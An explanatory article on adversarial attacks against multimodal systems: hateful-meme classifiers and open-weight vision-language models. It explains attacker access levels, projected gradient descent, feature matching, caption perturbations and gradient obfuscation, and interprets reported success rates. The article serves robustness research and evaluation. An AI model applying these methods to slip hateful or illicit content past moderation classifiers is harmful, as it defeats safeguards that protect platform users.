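# Attacker access levels in attacks on multimodal AI systems, and how to read reported success rates

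## Background: multimodal systems, adversarial examples and threat models

A multimodal AI system takes in more than one kind of data, most often an image and text, and gives one answer that depends on both. Social media companies use such systems to find hateful posts, and chat assistants use them to answer questions about photographs. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, the text or both that makes the system answer wrongly, though a person would still read the content the same way. Researchers usually measure how well an attack works by its success rate, the share of counted cases in which it achieved its goal.

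An attack's success rate depends heavily on what the researchers allow the attacker to know and do. An attacker with a copy of the system can calculate which pixels to change and by how much, while one without a copy has to work from a substitute or guess. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) sets out a range of such assumptions for systems that combine images and text, from an attacker who holds the whole system to one who holds none of it and knows no machine learning.

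### From image and text to an answer

The systems in that study classify memes as hateful or not hateful in three steps. First, a neural network called a feature extractor converts the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the picture contains. Second, another component either splits the text into word-like pieces called tokens or runs it through a language network such as BERT, which turns the whole caption into a vector. Third, a step called fusion combines image and text and produces the prediction.

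A classifier needs fusion to interpret memes whose meaning depends on both text and image. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today" printed over a photograph of a skunk. The caption and the photograph are each harmless alone, but together they form an insult that a classifier looking at only one of them could not detect.

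Designers can fuse image and text at different points. Late fusion averages the image vector and the text vector and passes the result to a small network that makes the prediction, though Kiela and colleagues describe their late-fusion model as averaging the final scores of an image network and a text network. Mid fusion joins the two vectors end to end instead of averaging them. Early fusion feeds the image vectors and the text tokens together into one large network, a multimodal transformer, which can relate individual words to parts of the picture.

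Today's vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, repeat the same three steps with larger parts. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the process as a chain of functions:

Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ), then Z_joint = f_fuse(Z₁, …, Zₙ), then Y = g(Z_joint)

Here Xᵢ is one input, such as the image, and Eᵢ is the encoder for that kind of input. The function f_fuse combines the encoded inputs, and g produces the output Y. In a typical vision-language model, the image encoder is called the vision encoder and serves as the feature extractor. A connector, often a small network, converts the image vectors into a form the language model accepts alongside text. The language model then does the rest of the combining and writes an answer, unlike the meme classifier, which gave only a verdict.

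The parts after the encoder receive only vectors, not pixels. An attacker who controls the vectors therefore controls all the information those parts receive about the image, even without knowing how they work. Jain and colleagues add that developers often use encoders that someone else trained, and that the weaknesses of these encoders carry over into the larger system.

### Grid features and region features

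The meme classifiers use two kinds of image features, and the difference between them decides what an outsider can get hold of.

Grid features come from an ordinary image-recognition network that processes the whole picture through many layers. The system uses the output of a late layer as its summary of the image. The Hateful Memes models use ResNet-152, a standard network of this kind, which is light enough for developers to train together with the rest of the classifier. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the copy inside the finished classifier no longer matches the public version.

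Region features come from an object detector, in this case one from the Faster R-CNN family. Its backbone network first turns the image into a feature map, a grid of vectors describing what is in each part of the image. The proposal head uses this map to suggest rough boxes that may contain objects. The prediction head then refines each box and classifies the object in it. Next, non-max suppression removes overlapping boxes so that each object has only one. The region features are the vectors that the prediction head computes for the remaining boxes, just before it assigns each object a class.

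Detectors of this kind are often too heavy to train along with the classifier. Evtimov and colleagues explain that developers instead download a public detector and use it without retraining. Anyone else can download the same detector and its weights.

"Without retraining" is not quite accurate here, because Kiela and colleagues took the output of one late layer of their detector and fine-tuned the layer that follows it. They describe the earlier layers, including the backbone, as unchanged, so an attacker with the public detector would still have most of the extractor, though perhaps not an exact copy of all of it.

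The same question applies to the vision encoder in a vision-language model. The developer may have used public weights unchanged, retrained them, or kept the encoder private from the start.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find such inputs systematically by using the model's gradients, and one of them did so for deep neural networks that recognise images.

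For images, most researchers add the condition that the change must be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x' as an adversarial example for a natural input x if x' lies within a distance ε of x, under some measure of distance, and the model misclassifies x'. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. The reasoning is that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label, so any change in the model's answer must be an error. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under that measure, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

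Finding an adversarial example then becomes an optimisation problem:

choose x' to minimise L(f(x')), subject to |x' − x| ≤ ε

Here, f is the model the attacker computes with, and L is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a hateful meme to pass as harmless, L could be the usual training loss with the label switched to "not hateful".

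The attacker's knowledge limits which f and L they can use. An attacker with access to the meme classifier can use it as f. An attacker with access to only the public object detector must use that as f, with a loss suited to a detector, such as the distance between the features of this image and those of another. Evtimov and colleagues built all their image attacks except random noise this way, using the same formula with different choices of f and L.

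An attacker cannot change text in tiny steps, as they can the brightness of a pixel, so there is no gradient to follow from one spelling to the next. For captions, Evtimov and colleagues instead searched through small edits such as typos, emojis and look-alike characters.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to attack the optimisation problem is projected gradient descent. Madry and colleagues developed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where they used the resulting images to train more robust networks. The gradient records, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then checks the budget. Any pixel that has drifted further than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the allowed range, which is the "projection"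 in the name. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats. Written out, one round is

next x = Proj(x − α · gradient of L at x)

where α sets the size of the step.

An invented image with two pixels, a = 0.60 and b = 0.50, illustrates the arithmetic. A toy classifier computes the score 2a − b and labels the image hateful if the score is above 0.42. The original image scores 0.70, so the classifier labels it hateful. The attacker wants to lower the score and uses it directly as the loss. The gradient is 2 for a and −1 for b, so darkening a or brightening b lowers the score. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.1 and uses a step size of α = 0.05.

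| | a | b | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | hateful |
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | hateful |
| Round 2, before projection | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (over budget) |
| Round 2, after projection | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | not hateful |

In the second round a moves to 0.40, which is 0.20 away from where it started and twice what the budget allows. Projection puts it back to 0.50. The change to b is within the budget and stays. The score ends at 0.40, just under the threshold, and the label flips. (Many implementations keep only the sign of the gradient, so that each pixel moves by exactly α. In this example they would reach the same point after two rounds.)

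With a budget of 0.05, the attack would have failed. The highest score any method could reach is 0.55, with a = 0.55 and b = 0.55. We can be sure of this only because the toy classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, which makes the best attack easy to work out by hand. A real network's gradient changes from point to point, so projected gradient descent may stop at an image that doesn't fool the network even though a better one exists within the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the true worst case is usually intractable, and that evaluators have to approximate it.

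### The parts of a threat model

An attacker's goal may be to cause any error at all or to produce one particular wrong answer. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender worries about malicious programs that pass as benign and may not care much about the reverse.

Knowledge covers the training data, weights, network design and outputs that the attacker holds or can find out. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes this knowledge from what the attacker can alter. For example, an attacker may have read all the training data without being able to change any of it.

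Permitted actions are the changes that the attacker may make. Researchers have to limit them, because an attacker who could tamper with the network's weights or swap the picture for a different one would trivially defeat any defence. The perturbation budget is one such limit. Another is a rule that people must still understand the meme in the same way, which is harder to check automatically.

Two studies can differ in any of these parts and still report their results as percentages. *Physical AI* warns against comparing these percentages directly when the threat models or objectives differ.

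### White-box, black-box and gray-box

Most of the literature classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of it, but may have query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows how the system represents its inputs as features but does not know the model that uses those features.

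For years, much of the research considered only the two extremes of attacker access, full knowledge of the system or none. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* observes that studies often treat a piece of knowledge as either present or absent. This is reasonable for a single network that one organisation trained from scratch and keeps on its own servers, because an outsider plausibly has all of it or nothing. It fits multimodal systems poorly because developers often assemble them from public and private parts. For example, a company might download a public object detector, train its own fusion network on top and keep that network secret. An outsider could then compute exact gradients through the detector but not through the fusion network. A white-box test would overstate that outsider's access, while a test that allows only queries would leave out the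 detector's gradients, which are the most useful information the outsider has.

Jain and colleagues consider gray-box assumptions especially relevant to multimodal models for this reason, yet they found few studies that make them. Of the 65 works whose experiments they catalogued, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, four assumed gray-box access, and nine mixed several levels.

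Authors also define the colours differently. Carlini and colleagues list access to the training data as a form of black-box access, whereas Evtimov and colleagues count it as gray-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a fourth category, "no-box", for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access, which other authors would call black-box. It is safer to state what the attacker knows and can access than to rely on the colour.

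### The study of meme classifiers

Evtimov, Howes, Dolhansky, Firooz and Canton did the work at Facebook AI, using the Hateful Memes dataset that Kiela and colleagues, also at Facebook AI, had released the same year. It contains 10,000 memes. For many of the hateful ones, it also includes a "benign confounder", a version with a different image or caption that makes the meme harmless, such as the sentence about smell printed over roses. The confounders stop a classifier from doing well by spotting suspicious words or pictures alone. Trained annotators agreed with the official labels 84.7% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still used 500 of the dataset's memes to test vision-language models.

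Evtimov and colleagues attacked six classifiers.

| Classifier | Image features | Fusion | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | grid | average, then small network | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Concat BERT | grid | join, then small network | 58.8% | 0.66 |
| MMBT Grid | grid | multimodal transformer | 62.2% | 0.70 |
| MMBT Region | region | multimodal transformer | 63.2% | 0.70 |
| Visual BERT | region | multimodal transformer | 59.9% | 0.70 |
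| Visual BERT, multimodal pretraining | region | multimodal transformer | 59.3% | 0.68 |

ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Half the test memes are hateful, so random guessing would get 50% accuracy. These classifiers are therefore weak, and weaker than the ones Kiela and colleagues reported. Their Visual BERT with multimodal pretraining reached 69.5% accuracy and a ROC AUC of 0.75. A classifier that is barely better than chance may also be easier to push from one answer to the other, so the attack results may not carry over to stronger systems.

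The attacker aimed to flip a meme's label, from hateful to harmless or the reverse, while keeping its meaning recognisable to people. For images, the budget was ε = 0.1, with steps of α = 0.05, but the paper does not state the scale of the pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the budget allows a change of about 25 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which people would often notice. If the budget applies after the usual rescaling of images for recognition networks, it allows a change of about 6 levels.

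The five attackers differ in what they hold:

- An attacker with **full access** holds the architecture and weights of the exact classifier under attack.
- An attacker with **dataset access** holds the training data and can train a similar classifier, but does not hold the one under attack.
- An attacker with **feature-extractor access** holds the network that turns images into features, but not the rest of the system.
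- A **skilled attacker without access** knows machine learning and can use public image classifiers, but holds no part of the system and cannot query it.
- An **unskilled attacker** has no machine-learning knowledge and can only add noise or make similar changes by hand.

The list does not include the attacker that "black-box" refers to in many papers, one who can only send inputs to the live system and read its answers.

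These distinctions matter in practice to content-moderation teams. Platforms can't have people check every post, so they use classifiers for many decisions, and some users have a motive to evade them. Evtimov and colleagues mention extremist groups that want violent material to stay up and sellers who want to disguise listings for drugs or counterfeit goods. Wrongly removing harmless posts also hurts the people who wrote them.

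The team's own choices also partly determine which attacker it faces. Training on a public dataset gives every outsider dataset access, and building on a public object detector to save money gives them feature-extractor access, however carefully the team guards the rest of the system. Such a team would learn little about its own exposure from a success rate for an attacker who has none of the system's data or parts, and a rate for full access would apply to an attacker who had already stolen the classifier.

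## Full access to the model

An attacker has full access when they have the architecture (which layers the network has and how they connect) and weights of the exact model under attack. They can then run the model on their own computer and get the same answers as the deployed system. Evtimov and colleagues treat this attacker as the most powerful of the five they consider and include it to show designers the worst case.

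### What full access permits

An attacker with full access to the model can compute gradients through all of it. In a meme classifier, the attacker can compute them from the final score back through the fusion step and the feature extractor to the image.

The attacker can also test each attempt offline, as often as they like. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and nobody at the platform sees it. Evtimov and colleagues' search through caption edits needed only this ability to test offline. They made many small random edits to a caption, discarded any version that differed too much from the original, and ran the classifier on the rest. They kept the versions that most reduced its confidence in the correct label and edited those again, until one changed the label or the search ended. With full access, this changed the label on roughly 25–30% of the memes that the classifiers had labelled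 correctly.

Finally, the attacker can adapt to any defence built into the model. If the developer blurs every image before classifying it, the attacker can add the same blur to their own copy of the model and look for a change to the image that still works after blurring. Researchers call an attack designed for a particular system or defence an adaptive attack.

Query access is much weaker than full access. The attacker sees only the model's outputs, so they have to estimate gradients by altering the image and observing how the output changes. Each query goes through the operator, who can limit the number of queries or notice a suspicious pattern.

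Knowing only the architecture is also weaker than it may sound. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, write the levels of access as sets of things the attacker knows:

white-box: {x, y, θ, A, ∇L}

gray-box: {x, y, A}

black-box: {(x, y)}

Here x is an input, y is the model's output for x, θ is the weights, A is the architecture and ∇L is the gradients. Anyone with θ and A can compute the gradients, so they are not really a separate item. Someone with only A can't compute them. They could train their own network with the same architecture, but it would almost certainly end up with different weights, so they would get the gradients of the copy and not those of the original model.

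NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which Evtimov and colleagues don't require for full access. This knowledge makes little difference to an attack on a finished model, because the attacker can compute the gradient at a given image from the weights without the training examples.

### Results on the meme classifiers

In the image attack, the full-access attacker ran projected gradient descent on the classifier itself to alter the image, and left the caption unchanged. Against the three classifiers with grid features, this flipped the labels of 98% of the memes they had originally labelled correctly (the paper gives 100% in another place). Every step in these classifiers is differentiable, so the attacker could follow the gradient from the output back to the pixels.

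Full-access attacks were much less successful against the three classifiers with region features. They flipped the verdict on 18% to 30% of the memes that the classifiers had originally labeled correctly, or 24% on average. The attacker again had the complete architecture and all the weights, but had no usable gradient from the verdict to the image.

The obstacle is the object detector's choice of bounding boxes. Suppose a detector finds two overlapping boxes around the same dog, with confidence scores of 0.81 and 0.80. Non-max suppression keeps the box with the higher score and drops the other. If the attacker brightens a few pixels and the scores become 0.80 and 0.81, the detector keeps the other box, and the fusion network receives a different vector. The gradient only describes smooth changes, so it does not capture this jump. Evtimov and colleagues add that small changes to the image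 could disproportionately affect the boxes and their features, which would make gradient descent unstable.

They therefore split the attack into two steps:

1. **Find a harmful feature vector.** They ignored the image and worked only with the multimodal transformer, which is differentiable. They placed one extra vector, y', in front of the image's own feature vectors and adjusted it by gradient descent until it pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. The caption and the other vectors stayed fixed.
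2. **Find an image that produces it.** They then changed the pixels, within the budget, so that the detector would output y' for every box it proposed.

The loss in the second step adds up how far each box's vector is from the harmful one:

L = Σᵢ ‖f(x')ᵢ − y'‖

where f(x')ᵢ is the vector that the detector computes for box i in the altered image x'.

The attack can lose strength between these steps. The first step doesn't ensure that an image within the budget can produce y'. The researchers also chose y' for its effect as one extra vector beside the original ones, but the second step pushes every box towards it. The combined effect may differ. The boxes can also shift as the pixels change. More access would not have fixed these weaknesses in the method, because the attacker already had full access to the model.

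Evtimov and colleagues also believe that stronger full-access attacks on region-feature classifiers are likely to exist, and they leave the search for them to future work. The 24% is therefore safest read as a lower bound on what a full-access attacker could do. They chose not to use the most advanced attacks of the time. Other researchers had already broken many defences with a straight-through estimator, which deals with steps that have no gradient. The attacker runs the real step in the forward pass but uses the gradient of a smooth function in the backward pass.

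Full access describes what the attacker has, not how good the attack is. A 24% success rate under full access means that one method, with one budget, flipped 24% of the memes. The other 76% may still be vulnerable to an attacker with the weights.

### Defences that block gradients

Researchers had made this mistake before, with defences for ordinary image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand full-access attackers, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to standard attacks. Athalye and colleagues found ways around this and showed that such defences could be broken.

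The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three forms of the effect:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that is not differentiable or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run, because the defence randomly changes the network or the input.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** become too large or too small to use, often because the defence passes the input through a network many times in a row.

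Box selection in an object detector has much the same effect as a shattered gradient, although its designers meant it only to find objects.

In all three cases the adversarial images still exist, but the attack fails to find them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that it's hard to tell whether a defence has removed adversarial examples or only hidden them. If attackers with less access succeed where full-access attackers fail, that is a strong sign the examples are only hidden, since more knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. The region-feature classifiers show this sign too: an attacker with access only to the object detector flipped the classification of 45% of memes.

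Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe how it became common to check a defence for five such signs and treat their absence as proof that its gradients were sound. They argue that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still seem strong because its gradients are blocked.

This concern still shapes how researchers present defences for vision-language models. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) states that its defence uses no non-differentiable steps or random obfuscation when it processes an image, so attackers get valid gradients. If this is correct, it rules out one reason for a misleadingly low success rate. The attack may still have been weak for other reasons, such as a poor choice of loss or too short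 a search.

### Attacks on current vision-language models

Researchers can test full-access attacks on any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. Even with full access, recent results vary widely with the attack, its goal and how the vision encoder was trained.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) provide the clearest comparison of a weaker and a stronger attack in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that normally uses CLIP, a popular vision encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They also replaced CLIP with encoders that had undergone adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images so that it learns to handle them correctly. One of these, FARE, is a version of CLIP retrained this way but kept close enough to the original to fit into existing models.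 Another, AdvXLCLIP-L, was adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions from the web.

The attacker wanted the model to describe images badly or answer questions about them wrongly. In the main comparison, the budget was 8/255, meaning the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The weaker and stronger attacks had the same access to the model. The weaker one pushed the model away from a single correct caption or answer. The stronger one used several correct answers, then put more effort into the images on which it had not yet succeeded.

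The results below are averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. Captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. Answers are scored by accuracy in per cent. For both, a low score means the attack worked well.

| Vision encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, weaker attack | Captions, stronger attack | Answers, no attack | Answers, weaker attack | Answers, stronger attack |
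|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

Ordinary CLIP offers almost no protection under either attack. FARE looks moderately robust under the weaker attack, but the stronger one, with no more knowledge or budget, cuts its caption score to a third of what it was under the weaker one. AdvXLCLIP-L is much more robust but still loses more than half its caption score. Adversarial training did not help when Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA model that still had the ordinary CLIP encoder. The caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack reduced it to zero.

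The same study retested an earlier defence that adds text to the prompt, such as a warning that someone may have tampered with the image. Its developers had reported better robustness but had tested it only against the weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, it made models with an ordinary encoder only marginally more robust.

Malik and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model produce a particular caption. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. With ordinary CLIP, nearly every targeted attempt succeeded at budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. FARE resisted some attempts at the smaller budget but failed against most at the larger one, while AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed these attacks. The test used only 25 images with three target captions each, so the exact rates are less certain than the averages in the table.

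Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found that untargeted attacks succeeded far more often than targeted ones on four other open-weight models. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model at budgets of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) or more. Targeted attacks, which tried to make the model describe an unrelated, randomly chosen image, succeeded between about 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the model and the budget. A second language model judged success by comparing the descriptions.

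Phi-3.5-Vision had the lowest targeted success rate, around 2%, and Zini and colleagues call it highly robust. That seems too generous, because their untargeted attacks succeeded against it in 93–97% of cases. To save computing power, they computed gradients only through the vision encoder, which makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models. A full-access attack that also used the language model's weights might do better against Phi-3.5-Vision, so the 2% is weak evidence of robustness.

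Zini and colleagues call their threat model white-box because the attacker has full access to the encoder. *VEAttack* (2025), which also attacks the vision encoder, classifies earlier attacks on visual features as gray-box. Gray-box is closer to what Zini and colleagues' attack requires, because an attacker could run it without the language model. The attack is therefore a case of feature-extractor access, even though the researchers had the whole model.

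With full access, an attacker can also pursue goals unrelated to the model's answer. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied unusually large values inside 25 open-weight vision-language models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In ten of these models, some images cause a small part of the picture's internal representation to take on values thousands of times larger than normal, which the researchers call visual spikes. They used the weights to work out what kind of internal signal sets off a spike, then altered images to create or remove one.

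A budget of 1/255, a single brightness level per pixel, was enough to cause the spikes in nine of the ten models. Yet the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93–100% of attempts. In one example, the measure of the spike rose from 204 to 19,628, but the model still answered "cheese". Scoring this attack by its effect on answers would suggest that it almost always failed, while scoring it by the spikes would suggest that most of these models are extremely fragile. The spikes may matter in practice because some methods for making models faster or cheaper use related internal signals to decide which parts of an image to keep.

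An attacker with only query access could not have pursued this goal directly, since the spikes don't appear in the output.

### Hard cases

The definition is simple for a single model that an attacker has downloaded in full. It's less clear for deployed products, which often surround the model with other software or modify it. One practical test has two parts: whether the attacker can reproduce the system's answers without contacting it, and whether they can compute gradients through everything that affects those answers. (If the system behaves randomly, they need to reproduce how often it gives each answer.)

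A developer may deploy an open-weight model with a private system prompt or filter. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A filter is separate software that blocks certain inputs or outputs. An attacker who has the weights but not the prompt or filter has full access to the model, but not to the product. Jain and colleagues therefore classify attackers as gray-box if they don't know the deployment configuration or the safety layers.

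The secret parts protect the product against some attacks more than others. In a typical vision-language model, the encoder processes the image before the model combines it with the text, so a hidden prompt doesn't change the image vectors. An attack that aims only to change those vectors would work just as well without knowing the prompt. An attack on the final wording is less certain, because the attacker has to guess the prompt or find an image that works with many prompts. A secret filter could also block an image that fools the model on the attacker's own computer.

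Malik and colleagues tested a similar case with random noise. The attacker had the architecture, weights and gradients of a LLaVA model, but did not know exactly what the user would do to the image before passing it to the model. The user added random noise, which greatly reduced the damage from attacks on the ordinary CLIP version. The researchers then tested an attacker who knew the user would add noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image, the standard way to handle stochastic gradients. The noise still helped considerably against this attacker.

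Malik and colleagues call this a "black-box" setting, which is confusing because the attacker holds all the weights. A more informative description is that the attacker had full access to the model but incomplete knowledge of the defence. They caution that the protection does not extend to fully white-box attackers who adapt to it, so the result should not count as robustness under full access.

If an app runs the model on the phone itself, the weights are on the device. An attacker who can extract them and work out the architecture has full access. An attacker who can only use the app has query access, with no operator watching or limiting the queries, and could reproduce every answer but not compute gradients. Encryption may make extraction harder, but if the attacker eventually gets the weights out, it has only delayed full access. The phone version may also differ from the one on the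 company's servers, for example because the developer compressed it to save memory. The extracted weights would then give full access to the phone version but not to the server version.

An attacker who steals a model's weights has full access, just as someone who downloads a public model does, provided the weights match the deployed version. If the developer has retrained the model since the theft, images that fool the stolen version may well fool the new one, but the attacker can no longer be sure of this by testing offline.

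**A fine-tuned copy of a public model.** Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data. An attacker with the public original doesn't have the company's weights, so this isn't full access, even if the two models are nearly identical. But the attacker may still have an exact copy of the company's vision encoder. Ye and colleagues report that developers commonly leave it unchanged and retrain only the connector and the language model. In that case, the attacker has feature-extractor access to the company's model and can use the public model as a close substitute for the rest.

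Zini and colleagues suggest that attackers can use images made on a public model against any system with the same architecture or the same encoder. This is plausible if the encoder is unchanged, because both systems then compute the same image vectors. A shared architecture alone is a much weaker basis, because the weights could be entirely different.

Ngnawé and colleagues' results suggest that related models can share some weaknesses and differ in others. When models built on the same language model produced visual spikes, the spikes arose in the same part of the network, but the share of images that caused spikes differed by up to 87 percentage points between models with the same base. The developers of these models had added vision to a text-only model, which is a bigger change than ordinary fine-tuning. A lightly fine-tuned copy would probably stay closer to its original, but an attacker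 who has only the original would have to try the image on the company's system to find out.

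## Access to the feature extractor or to the training data

An attacker with feature-extractor access has the exact network the system uses to turn images into vectors, but none of the components after it. They can run any image through the extractor and compute gradients from its output back to the pixels, but they can't compute the system's final answer. An attacker with access to the training data can use it to build a similar model, but has no part of the deployed one.

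### Why the extractor can be enough

The whole system can be written as

output = h(E(x), t)

where x is the image, t is the text, E is the feature extractor and h is everything after it, including the fusion step and any language model. Suppose the attacker wants the system to treat their image x like some other image y. For the skunk meme, y could be the photograph of roses that makes the same caption harmless. If the attacker finds an altered version x' of the skunk picture such that E(x') = E(y), then

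h(E(x'), t) = h(E(y), t)

The system must give the altered skunk picture and the roses the same answer, whatever h is, because h receives identical numbers for both. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through h or to know what kind of fusion the system uses.

The argument holds only if E covers everything the system does to the image, including any resizing, and the image reaches h by no other route. Even then, there may be no x' within the perturbation budget that matches y, since changing each pixel by a few brightness levels may not be enough to give a skunk the features of roses. The system also may not give y the answer the attacker wants. If the classifier wrongly labels the roses meme hateful, it will label a perfectly matched skunk meme hateful too. The attacker can't check how the system classifies y without h.

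### When the match is only approximate

In practice the search usually ends with a gap, d = ‖E(x') − E(y)‖, between the features the attacker wanted and the ones they got. How much this matters depends on how smooth h is. If the score that h computes changes by at most K for each unit of distance between feature vectors, then

|h(E(x'), t) − h(E(y), t)| ≤ K · d

Suppose a classifier labels a meme hateful when its score is above 0.50. The roses meme scores 0.30, and K is 0.04. If the attacker brings the skunk meme's features within 4 units of the roses meme's, the altered skunk meme can score at most 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, so its label is certain to flip. At 8 units, the bound is 0.62, which is above the threshold, so the attack may or may not work.

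An attacker with only the extractor can measure d but not K or the score of the roses meme, so they make d as small as possible and hope that's enough. For a large network, K may be so big that the bound guarantees nothing. The attack can still succeed, because K reflects the direction of feature error that changes h's output most, and the actual error may lie in a direction that barely affects the output. If h contains a step whose output can jump, such as a choice between two candidates with almost equal scores, the bound doesn't hold for any K.

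Many attacks on vision-language models skip the target image and simply push E(x') as far as possible from E(x). They have no such guarantee, since the features could move a long way in directions that h ignores. *VEAttack* proves a partial result for models whose connector multiplies the image vectors by a matrix W:

change after the connector ≥ σ · change before the connector

Here σ is the smallest singular value of W, which is the smallest factor by which W can scale a vector's length. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the measured value was about 0.597, so a shift of 10 units in the encoder's output would shift the language model's input by at least about 5.97 units. The bound doesn't extend to the model's answers, because the language model could give the same answer for quite different input vectors.

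### Matching features on the meme classifiers

Evtimov and colleagues used feature matching against the three meme classifiers with region features. Their loss was

L = ‖f(x') − f(y)‖

where f is the object detector's feature map and y is an image that reverses the meme's true label when paired with the same caption. To disguise a hateful meme, the attacker moves its feature map towards that of a harmless one. The reverse works the same way.

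The detector computes both its boxes and the features of each box from this feature map, so two images with the same map get the same boxes and features. The attacker therefore needs a gradient only through the backbone, which is differentiable. The box selection that obstructed the full-access attack comes later and becomes part of h. Kiela and colleagues fine-tuned one late layer of their detector, but that layer also comes after the feature map, so the fine-tuning doesn't affect the matching.

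The attack flipped 45% of memes on average, more than the 24% that the full-access attack managed with a less effective method.

Evtimov and colleagues measured the 45% success rate on a smaller set of memes, because the attack needs a suitable y for each one. The dataset's hand-made benign confounders supply a y when they change only the picture, so the set was limited to the 483 test memes that had a counterpart with the same text and the opposite label.

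The attacker in this experiment had the extractor and, for every meme, a hand-made target image with a known label. A real attacker could find their own targets, since anyone who writes a hateful meme can probably think of a picture that would make its caption harmless. But that takes some effort for each meme, and the classifier might still label the result hateful. The 45% is best read as the result for an attacker with the extractor and a supply of well-chosen targets.

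Even perfect feature matching would not have flipped the label of every meme. The classifiers were right on only about 60% of the test set, so they must often have given a meme and its counterpart the same label. In such a pair, giving one image the features of the other would not change the label. Shared labels are more likely because both memes in a pair have the same text, and Evtimov and colleagues describe the models as heavily dependent on text. Some of the failures may therefore be cases where the attacker matched the features well but the classifier mislabeled the target.

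### Access to the training data

With dataset access, the attacker trains their own multimodal classifier on the same data, runs a full-access attack on it, and uses the resulting images against the target classifier. This relies on transfer, where an input made to fool one model also fools another. Classifiers trained on the same examples may make similar mistakes. On average, the attack changed the classifiers' labels for 44% of the memes they had originally labelled correctly. Evtimov and colleagues seem to give this figure for the grid-feature classifiers, as the counterpart to the 45% for region features.

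Dataset access also helps the attacker alter captions, which access to the image feature extractor does not. The attacker can run the full-access caption search on their own classifier. This flipped 16–19% of memes, compared with 9–15% for random edits under the same limit on the size of the change. When Evtimov and colleagues combined the altered images with the altered captions, the dataset-access attacker fooled Concat BERT on 73% of the memes it had labelled correctly and MMBT Grid on 67%. They ran no combined attack for feature-extractor access because that kind of access has no equivalent for text.

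An attacker can have the extractor's weights without the training memes and their labels, or the reverse. Evtimov and colleagues call the attacker with the dataset "strictly more powerful", but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Under those definitions, an attacker with the extractor can compute exact gradients through part of the deployed system, which the attacker with the dataset may be unable to do.

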